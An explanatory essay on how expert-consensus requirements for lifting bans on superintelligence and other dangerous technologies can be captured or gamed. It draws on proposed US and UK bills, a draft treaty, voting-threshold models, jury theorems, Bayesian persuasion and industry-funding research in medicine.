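# How requirements for expert consensus on dangerous technologies can be captured or gamed

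## What a consensus condition is and where one has been proposed for superintelligence

A consensus condition is a rule that lifts a restriction, or grants a permission, only when the relevant experts broadly agree that something is safe. American food law contains one, and some governments have set a similar condition for new nuclear plants. Since 2025, campaigners have asked for one to govern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. These conditions are appealing because legislators cannot judge a reactor or a neural network themselves and can leave the question to people who can. But they also give everyone affected by the law an interest in what the experts conclude.

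In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done in a safe and controllable way. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Stephen Fry. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 names, including his own. FLI also published a US poll in which 64% of respondents held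 that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the safety condition is the main demand, and the prohibition applies only until it is met. But the Statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who counts as an expert, how much agreement is "broad", or who declares that the condition has been met. The list of signatories doesn't show who counts as an expert either, since it includes actors and a prince as well as people who build neural networks.

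The default is the legal rule that applies while experts still disagree. Under the Statement it would be prohibition, but in the US and the UK it is currently permission, because neither country has enacted a ban. The expert pool is the set of people whose agreement counts toward the condition. Capture means lasting influence by an interested party over the experts, the body they sit on or the evidence, so that findings follow that party's interest. Gaming means meeting or blocking the condition on paper by exploiting its wording or procedure, without adding to anyone's knowledge of the technology. It is usually quicker than capture and takes fewer resources. A minister could game the condition by appointing five sympathetic scientists and reporting their view as the view of science, and an opponent of the technology could do so by adding questions to a panel's list so that the panel never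 finishes.

Honest error and honest disagreement among experts are neither capture nor gaming. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A field can split like that without bribery, because the evidence is thin and people weigh it differently. Capture differs from error in that the finding would have been different had the interested party stayed away. That is often hard to establish, since a captured panel and an honestly mistaken one may publish the same report. An accusation of capture therefore needs evidence about who paid, who chose the members and who wrote the draft, not just dislike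 of the result.

### Where someone can attack a condition

People who want a consensus condition to be judged met or unmet can try to influence who counts as an expert, what evidence the experts see, what question they answer, or who records the answer.

Deciding who counts as an expert on AI is difficult because many of the people who know the strongest models best work for the companies that sell them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that current staff at AI companies have endorsed a ban, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems and a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Excluding company employees to guard against capture would remove these supporters of a ban along with the colleagues who disagree with them.

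A party that controls the evidence can shape expert consensus without having to influence the experts directly. For example, a developer can publish only its reassuring test results, and a government can classify inconvenient ones.

People have already read the Statement's condition in several ways. Its wording concerns whether the development of superintelligence *will be done* safely, which is partly a forecast about how companies and states will behave. FLI's summary of its poll uses the simpler phrase "safe and controllable", which sounds like a property of the technology. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic, took the condition to mean "until proven safe". thezvi, a supporter, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. These differences in wording can change a scientist's answer. One who believes that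 good methods of control exist, but that firms racing one another would not use them, would say yes to the question about the technology and no to the question about whether development will be done safely.

Whoever then writes up the answer has some latitude in how to describe it. FLI's handling of its own poll is a small example. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, and FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%. But a person who doesn't support unregulated development may still favour a fast, regulated race, or have no view at all. The poll concerns public buy-in rather than scientific agreement, but a body summarising what scientists think would have the same latitude.

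### How three later proposals would end

Legislators and researchers have since written longer texts, and these show what happens to the condition when someone has to draft it.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes the ban as permanent, and the sponsors' summary contains no test for lifting it, so lifting it would take another act of Congress. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is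 fully staffed and has set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) uses the looser phrase "up and running". A department can run for a long time with vacancies, so requiring full staffing could make the pause last years longer.

After the pause, developers would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Experts would serve on an advisory board, but the end of the pause would not depend on the board's agreement, or on anyone's agreement that advanced AI is safe.

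That removes most of the opportunity to manufacture a scientific consensus, but ordinary politics could still affect when the pause ends. A president who wanted to end it could fill the posts quickly and sign minimal rules, while a Congress that wanted to prolong it could underfund the department. Both would be gaming, but journalists and courts can observe such moves more easily than a slow change in who funds a research field. The question may stay hypothetical for some time. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

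The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to develop a superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. It would also criminalise steps towards superintelligence, including automated AI research. The bill sets no expiry date for the prohibition and no procedure for lifting it.

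Under Sobel's bill, voluntary safety commitments would not be a defence, and a court deciding whether someone was reckless would give no credit for precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one from being built. Sobel's own argument is narrower than his bill. He warned in PoliticsHome that nobody will control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". Other methods might therefore do better, but the bill provides no way for anyone to show that they do.

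Expert judgement does enter the British text lower down. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement in listed dangerous skills, such as hacking or manipulating people. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful, so the test depends on one hypothetical expert rather than on what most experts think. The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules, lay the reasoning before Parliament and review it at least every six months. Inspectors could test a company's systems, but the Home Secretary could publish only high-level or aggregated conclusions. This secrecy presumably keeps developers from training their systems to pass the test, but outside scientists would have to agree or disagree about results they had never seen.

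More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government does not support it, though ministers are exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

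Neither ban is strictly permanent, because a later legislature can repeal it. Before doing so, its members would want to know whether superintelligence had become safe, and they would ask experts. Expert consensus would again be a condition, but an informal one, with even fewer rules about whom to ask than the Statement has.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is closest to the Statement, at least in its main text. They present it as a picture of what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They suggest that states might lift the restrictions once there is a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, "an established consensus" that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a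 globally monitored development project. They leave the exact conditions open to debate.

The model treaty in their appendix omits these conditions from its articles on amendment and duration. Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in time. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the Executive Council reaches consensus, and under Article III that council initially consists of the United States and China, so either can block an amendment. Other states may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. A technical body can propose new limits on AI training without a formal amendment, but either government can veto them. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still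 act against it, by force as a last resort, if it then pursued superintelligence.

"Consensus" means agreement among scientists in the main text and agreement between two governments in the treaty articles. Scher and colleagues count the high bar as a merit because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it would also let Washington or Beijing keep the limits in place despite a sound scientific finding that supported relaxing them. And if both governments wanted to proceed, the articles would not require any alignment researcher to agree first.

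### Ball's objection to "until proven safe"

Ball, who had advised the White House on AI earlier in 2025, attacked the Statement as soon as it appeared. According to thezvi, his first complaint was that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", since stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. His second, more unusual complaint was about the safety clause, because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Ball wrote that he would have kept silent if the Statement had only declared that nobody should ever develop superintelligence.

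People might object more to a conditional ban than to a permanent one, perhaps because a condition needs institutions to carry it out, while a permanent ban can remain a statement of values. Someone must run the experiments that would show safety, and someone must judge the results. If the experiments require systems close to superintelligence, the law either forbids them, so the condition can never be met, or licenses them to a chosen few, who end up holding the most powerful systems in the world.

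Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had imagined that the drafters added the clause as a compromise to make the Statement more attractive to people like Ball. He may well be right about why they added it, but that does not address whether it would work. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent in general, arguing that they let people discover that others share their concern, and that specific plans can follow. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what form the plans would take, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark argued that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence.

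Tegmark's precedent supports the prohibition better than the condition. Lawmakers who banned child labour had to settle ages and hours, but they did not promise to lift the ban once experts agreed that child labour had become safe, so they never needed a pool of experts or anyone to record the experts' verdict. The same is true of the abolition of slavery, a comparison that Ball granted made some sense. Alexander's defence is stronger because a one-sentence statement cannot be a statute, but the defence leaves for later the part Ball was asking about.

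The MIRI draft does provide for research. It would leave small training runs unrestricted, allow medium-sized ones under inspection, and let the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, subject to either government's veto. Alignment work on modest systems could continue for decades. But Scher and colleagues also expect the far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers working within the treaty could not observe the hardest cases directly, and a consensus would have to rest on theory and extrapolation from weaker systems. Some scientists would accept that as sufficient evidence. Others would insist on observing the advanced systems that the treaty exists to prevent, and they could withhold their agreement indefinitely in good faith.

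## How the threshold decides whether agreement is easier to force or to block

Scientists who withhold their agreement in good faith can keep a ban in place only if there are enough of them, and the number needed depends on how much agreement the law requires. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify this threshold, but a simple model shows how much it matters.

Suppose every member of the expert pool answers either "safe" or "unsafe". A share *a* always answers "safe", whatever the evidence, and a share *b* always answers "unsafe". The rest are honest, in the sense that they follow the evidence, and a share *p* of them answers "safe". If *T* is the threshold, meaning the share of "safe" answers that the law demands, the pool meets the condition when

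a + p(1 − a − b) ≥ T.

The committed members in *b* include any scientist who sincerely believes that no evidence from weaker systems could ever be enough, as well as anyone a rival firm pays to say so.

Suppose that a fifth of the honest experts mistakenly judge an unsafe technology to be safe, so that *p* is 0.2, and that nobody always answers "unsafe". A company that wants a false finding of safety must then control a share *a* of the pool that is at least (T − 0.2)/0.8. This share is 87.5% when the threshold is 90%, and falls to 50% when the threshold is 60%.

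If 95% of the honest experts recognise a safe technology as safe, and nobody always answers "safe", an opponent can block a finding of safety when *b* exceeds 1 − T/0.95. That is just above 5% of the pool at a 90% threshold and about 37% at a 60% threshold.

| Threshold | Share needed to force approval of the unsafe technology | Share needed to block approval of the safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | about 47% |
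| 60% | 50% | about 37% |
| 75% | about 69% | about 21% |
| 90% | 87.5% | just above 5% |
| 95% | about 94% | any share above zero |

A higher threshold guards against false approval but lets a small group block a technology. Forcing and blocking agreement are equally hard at a threshold of about 54%, where either requires 43% of the pool. Someone who thinks a false approval could end in human extinction may well accept letting 5% of experts block approval, but people would go without whatever good a safe technology would have done while it was blocked.

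A developer could not easily overcome the veto by buying supporters either. At a threshold of 90%, with six committed opponents in a pool of 100, it would need 14 committed supporters to restore the finding of safety. Against eight opponents it would need 52, and against ten it would need all the remaining 90. The number rises so fast because nearly everyone the developer wins over would have answered "safe" anyway.

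The figures of 20% and 95% are assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. If only 85% of honest experts recognised the safe technology as safe, a 90% threshold would keep it banned even with no blockers, and the developer would have to control a third of the pool to obtain a true finding. The model also assumes that the company recruits experts without regard to how they would otherwise have answered. If it could recruit only those who would have answered "unsafe", it would need 70% of the pool at the higher threshold and 40% at the lower.

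On a small panel, chance errors by honest members also matter. Suppose 18 of 20 members must agree, and each honest member independently has a 95% chance of recognising that a safe technology is safe. The panel then approves it 92% of the time with no blockers, 75% of the time with one, and 40% of the time with two.

### Adding and removing members

A government that appoints a panel can also change its membership, which has been fixed so far. Of 100 honest experts judging the unsafe technology, 20 answer "safe". A minister who wants to reach 60% could appoint 100 supporters or dismiss 67 doubters. Reaching 90% would take 700 appointments but only 78 dismissals. When the threshold is high, narrowing the definition of an expert to exclude doubters therefore forces agreement with far fewer changes than packing the panel. A high threshold also makes agreement easier to block. Six hostile appointments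 would be enough to stop a finding of safety for the safe technology at 90%, compared with 59 at 60%.

New members can also repair a panel. If six blockers sit in a pool of 100, adding 15 honest experts lowers the blockers' share enough for the safe technology to pass a 90% threshold. But enlarging a pool tends to bring in people who know less about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that weaker members lower the average competence, while a larger group gives individual errors more chance to cancel out, and either effect can be larger.

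Independence doesn't guarantee agreement either. Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulated a parliament of 1,000 members with a majority party, a minority party and independents chosen by lot. On average, a quarter of the independents support a typical proposal. Under simple majority, adding independents improved the parliament's performance up to a point, because the larger party could no longer pass everything alone. Under strong supermajorities, adding independents could produce a minority veto or a breakdown of coordination. By their formulas, the two parties and a quarter of the independents together fall short of a simple majority once there are more than 665 independents, and short of a two-thirds majority once there are more than 443. These legislators vote on their interests, not on questions with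 a true answer, so the result applies to how votes are counted and not to their accuracy.

### When experts make the same mistake

The usual reason for trusting a large group of experts over a single one is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two answers, one of them correct. If each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

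Experts' errors are rarely independent, even when the experts never speak to one another. They have read the same studies and learned the same methods, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that allows for this. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the probability that the shared circumstances point toward the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. If the shared evidence misleads in one case out of ten and otherwise points toward the truth, even a very large group will be wrong in about one case out of ten.

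The forcing-and-blocking model represents shared evidence as a jump in *p*, the share of honest experts who call the unsafe technology safe. An influential but flawed study might raise *p* from 20% to 90%. The pool would then meet a 90% threshold even if no expert had been captured, so an interested party may prefer to choose the evidence rather than the experts.

Influence within the field has a similar effect. A common model has an opinion leader whose judgement other voters copy with some probability. Suppose 101 experts and their leader are each right 60% of the time when judging alone, but the experts copy the leader half the time. When the leader is wrong, each expert's chance of being right falls to 30%, so the majority is almost certainly wrong too. Copying lowers the majority's accuracy from about 98% to about 60%, the same as the leader's. A company that won over the leader would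 usually get the result it wanted.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the opinion-leader model into covariance and correlation, the standard measures of how far votes move together, so that results about one can be applied to the other. A regulator could not simply measure the correlation between experts and correct for it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that groups with identical correlations between each pair of voters can have very different majority accuracy. It also cites Krishna Ladha's finding that negative dependence between groups can improve a majority's accuracy, even when some voters are poorly informed. This is a reason to include rival schools of thought, although under a high threshold each school may also hold a veto.

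A shared bias can also make complete agreement less convincing than near-agreement. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this for police line-ups. They assumed even odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. In a fair line-up, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty, because after a few identifications, each further one is stronger evidence of a biased line-up than of a guilty suspect.

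Experts on a settled question should agree far more often than eyewitnesses do, so the effect is weaker for them, but it doesn't disappear. This example keeps the earlier figures for honest experts and assumes that they judge independently, that the technology is as likely to be safe as not, and that there is a 1% chance of hidden pressure making everyone answer "safe". Twenty unanimous "safe" answers then imply a 97% probability that the technology is safe. A hundred imply only 61%, because about five honest experts in a hundred should dissent by mistake even if the technology is safe.

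### When experts vote with the outcome in mind

The model's honest experts report what their own evidence suggests. In 1998 the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied jurors who think strategically instead, and concluded that juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a less demanding one.

In their model, each of twelve jurors has a private, imperfect piece of evidence about the defendant. They vote at the same time without discussing it, and all of them want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The defendant is acquitted unless the vote to convict is unanimous, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven all vote to convict. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that the vote matters only if the other eleven have seen evidence of guilt. This reasoning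 is sound if everyone else votes on their own evidence, but once many jurors follow it, a unanimous verdict no longer means that twelve people saw evidence of guilt.

The effect can be large. Suppose twelve jurors start with even odds of guilt, each has evidence that is right 80% of the time, and each wants to convict only if at least 90% sure. If conviction must be unanimous, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 58% of the time in the model's equilibrium, and the jury convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 65% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough, the jurors could do no better than vote as their evidence indicates, and the jury would convict 0.4% of the innocent and acquit about 2% of the guilty. On a panel that must agree unanimously that a technology is safe, voting to convict corresponds to voting to declare it safe. Unanimity would then produce somewhat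 more false approvals than a seven-vote rule and keep most safe technologies banned.

The main objection came from Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), which added two features of real trials to the model. Juries that cannot agree may cause a mistrial, and jurors talk to one another. With either feature, honest voting becomes an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity avoids errors better than any other rule. Mistrials have no close parallel under a consensus condition, since a divided panel usually leaves the existing law in place, much as a divided jury acquits in the original model. The result for communication does apply well, because scientists on a panel spend most of their time discussing evidence. Gerardi and Yariv's *Deliberative Voting* also notes that most earlier theory had left out deliberation before the vote.

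Deliberation may be a reason to prefer high thresholds. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can vote for one of two options or keep gathering information. In the model, rules closer to unanimity led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule was more vulnerable to impatient members. But this committee stops only when a qualified majority backs one of the options. Under a consensus condition, the existing law stays in place until experts agree, so members who prefer it don't need to win a vote and can gain from delay. Members may also stop discussing the evidence truthfully if they would want different decisions on the same evidence, as a company scientist and a campaigner might.

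Experiments support part of the strategic theory. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that subjects still voted strategically when nobody told them how reliable their evidence was, a situation closer to a real juror's. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that subjects behaved quite differently when juries voted in sequence than when they voted simultaneously, although earlier theory had extended the counterintuitive predictions to sequential voting.

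For a consensus condition, the Feddersen–Pesendorfer result probably matters most on small panels that need unanimity and discuss little. In a survey of thousands of scientists, few respondents would consider what follows if their own answer decides the outcome. Misreporting their views to get the policy they prefer seems a more likely strategy. A scientist who thinks a technology is probably safe but distrusts the companies that would deploy it might answer "unsafe" to keep the ban, and one who thinks it is probably unsafe but fears losing an industry might answer "safe".

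### The same panel under a ban and under a permission

Imagine a panel of 20 experts, of whom 14 consider a technology safe and six consider it unsafe. Any change in the law requires 18 of them to agree. Neither side has 18 votes, so the default decides the outcome. The technology stays banned if the law bans it until 18 experts call it safe, and it stays on the market if the law permits it until 18 call it unsafe.

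*Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) formally states such a rule, in which the alternative wins if enough members prefer it to the status quo, and otherwise the status quo wins. An undecided member therefore counts as a vote for the existing law. Under the ban, opponents of the technology could lose three of their six experts and still keep it off the market, while the developer would have to win over four more. Under the permission, the developer could lose 11 of its 14 experts and still sell the product, while the opponents would need 12 more.

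The model gives the same asymmetry for larger pools. To get a ban on the unsafe technology lifted at a threshold of 60%, the developer needs half the pool to answer "safe" regardless of the evidence, but to prevent a ban it needs just over a quarter. At a threshold of 90%, it needs nobody to prevent a ban, because only 80% of honest experts recognise the danger. An opponent of the safe technology needs just above 5% of the pool to keep an existing ban at a threshold of 90%, but about 89% to impose a new one. These figures assume a single vote, and rules on revoting and deadlines would change them.

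Those who benefit from the default therefore have a reason to keep experts divided, and those who want the law changed have a reason to manufacture agreement. The United States and Britain allow the development of superintelligence by default, so developers there benefit from disagreement as long as legislators wait for experts to agree before acting. The Statement would reverse the default, so developers would need experts to agree, and continued disagreement would help those who want the prohibition to last.

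## Manufactured agreement: how sponsors make a product look settled as safe

A company that can't sell a product until experts agree that it is safe may try to manufacture that agreement. Manufactured agreement is apparent expert consensus that comes from funding, selection or pressure rather than from the evidence. Controlling enough experts to pass a high threshold would be expensive, but a company that funds research can change what honest experts read and, over time, who becomes an expert.

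### From the choice of question to the choice of scientist

Sponsors can start by choosing which questions to fund. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between sedentary lifestyles and obesity, and that tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Both links are real, and the research may be excellent, but someone who surveys a literature with many papers on exercise and few on sugar will tend to conclude that exercise matters more.

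After choosing a question, researchers must choose a method, and some methods favour the product. In one study, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, counted a benefit to users' well-being as statistically significant if the p-value was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than one time in ten. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of comparisons. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the team treated the result as not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have counted as significant under the rule the earlier study used for benefits. Either rule is defensible, but researchers bias the evidence if they apply the stricter one only to unwelcome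 results.

The company can then decide which results to publish. If it runs ten sound studies of a harmful product, each with an 80% chance of detecting the harm, it should expect about two to miss it. It can publish those two and withhold the other eight. Outsiders cannot easily detect this, because the two published studies are genuine.

Ghostwriting comes later, when someone has to summarise the field. Company employees write a paper, and outside scientists put their names on it. Review articles are an attractive target because regulators and doctors often read a review instead of the dozens of studies it covers. Carleton University's *Scientific Capture* uses the term "ghost-management" for the whole system by which companies covertly shape a literature, which includes ghostwriting, suppressing unwelcome results and neutralising independent academics.

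A sponsor can promote scientists who already agree with it by funding their laboratories and inviting them to chair conferences. Companies that add new ingredients to American food can even choose the panel that judges whether those ingredients are safe.

Most of the ways sponsors make a product look settled as safe involve no fraud. Ghostwriting is the exception because it misleads readers about who wrote a paper, but even a ghostwritten review can report every study accurately.

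### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would save lives. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use the history of these drugs to show that money can bias a field without changing any scientist's mind.

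Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed the idea, was cautious about it. He warned that the drugs could sometimes make an arrhythmia worse, and researchers around him judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Others, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats instead, which made the drugs look good and took days or weeks. A study of survival took years and cost far more.

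Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. Manufacturers convened a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive". R. A. Winkle had been another early enthusiast, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. The funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Counting heartbeats became the default method, even among researchers without industry money.

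In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he began working with industry. The companies chose him for views he already held, so he could honestly say that their money had not influenced him.

Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. To rule out unconscious corruption as well, they simulated a community of 20 researchers whose beliefs aren't affected by who pays them. The researchers choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Patients actually do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. Each researcher keeps testing whichever option currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a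 probability given new evidence. But their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone already in the field. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

A company then pays for more trials by every researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Suppose five of the 20 researchers qualify. Each of the 20 would run 75 trials per round without the money, and the company pays for 100 more from each of the five. This raises the share of newcomers those five train from 25% to about 44%. The newcomers they train use the same method, so the company funds them too.

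In the simulations, even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the chance further. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select.

Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent agency that gave public money to the most productive researchers. Industry money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive, so the agency gave them still more, and the community did worse. The community did considerably better when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity. A grant committee might find that rule hard to defend, since it would have to disregard good papers by honest people.

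The simulations show that industrial selection can happen, but not how strong it is in a real field. They also assume that a company can tell in advance which methods will favour its product, which was easy for the heart drugs but may not be elsewhere. The error about the heart drugs was eventually corrected, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in correcting it. But the correction could have come too late for a consensus condition, because a law that lifted a ban when cardiologists agreed could have lifted it years before the trial. In the forcing-and-blocking model, industrial selection would raise *p*, the share of honest experts who answer "safe", just as a flawed study would.

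### What a sponsor can gain from a test that everyone understands

The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model ignore how funding has changed the mix of methods around them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sponsor can gain even when its audience understands exactly what the sponsor is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the full result to a judge, but the same numbers work for a technology.

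Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system has a 30% chance of being safe, and judges will approve it if they become at least 50% confident that it is. They would never approve it without a test, and would approve it 30% of the time with a perfect one. The developer can win approval more often with a lenient test that passes every safe system and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 such systems, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for the judges to approve it. They approve 60 of the 100 systems, even though they know that only 30 are safe and that the developer designed the test to win approval.

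Each of the judges' approvals is reasonable given what the test reveals. But they reach the right decision for 70 systems out of 100, the same number they would have got right by rejecting everything, so the test benefits only the developer.

The maximum approval rate is the initial probability that the product is safe divided by the confidence the judges require. With an initial probability of 30% and a 90% standard, the maximum is 0.3/0.9, or 33%, and the developer must use a much stricter test to reach it.

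| Confidence the judges require | Highest possible approval rate | Share of unsafe systems that the test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 43% |
| 75% | 40% | about 14% |
| 90% | about 33% | about 5% |
| 95% | about 32% | about 2% |

The confidence each expert requires is separate from *T*, the share of experts who must agree. If all the experts start with the same beliefs, require the same confidence and see the same public test, they change their minds together. A lenient test could then persuade all of them at once, so raising *T* from 60% to 90% would make no difference, though requiring each expert to be more confident would.

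Forcing the developer to publish every result doesn't solve the problem either, because the model already assumes that every result is published. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sponsor gains at least as much under this assumption as under any other form of communication with a rational audience. The sponsor needs the judges to trust a pass, and they trust it because they know that a fail would also have been reported. Registering trials in advance, which medical journals require, prevents a company from hiding a result but leaves it free to choose a weak test.

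Adding an independent second test may not reduce approvals if the developer can loosen its own test in response. If the second test passed every safe system and caught half of the unsafe ones, approvals would fall from 60% to 45% as long as the developer kept its original test. But a developer who knew about the second test could loosen its own to pass six in seven unsafe systems instead of three in seven, which would bring approvals back to 60%. The independent test lowers that ceiling only if it passes fewer than three in seven unsafe systems by itself.

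The gain also depends on the judges having to decide yes or no. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbying group pays for a study to influence a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The group does best with either a fully revealing study or, if its interests are far enough from the public's, no study at all. A partly informative study gains it nothing, because there is no threshold at which a small change in the politician's beliefs flips the decision. A consensus condition creates such a threshold, because a ban is either lifted or not. Where the law already permits a product and experts already think it is probably safe, the company does best to commission no research, because any result could only hurt it.

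Given the lobbying result, Kamenica and Gentzkow were puzzled that industry-funded studies so often favour the industry. They suggested that the audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may distort the findings afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in their example.

### The funding effect in medicine and tobacco research

Sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor, a pattern called the funding effect. Researchers have measured it mostly in medicine, where trial reports usually name the funder and trials are similar enough to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, pools 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry,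 and the Body of Medical Science*.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

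The comparison most relevant to a condition about safety is the one on harms, but only four papers in the review addressed it. The estimated ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been much more or much less likely than others to report favourable results on harms. The funding effect is well established for findings on whether a medicine works, but much less so for findings on whether it is dangerous.

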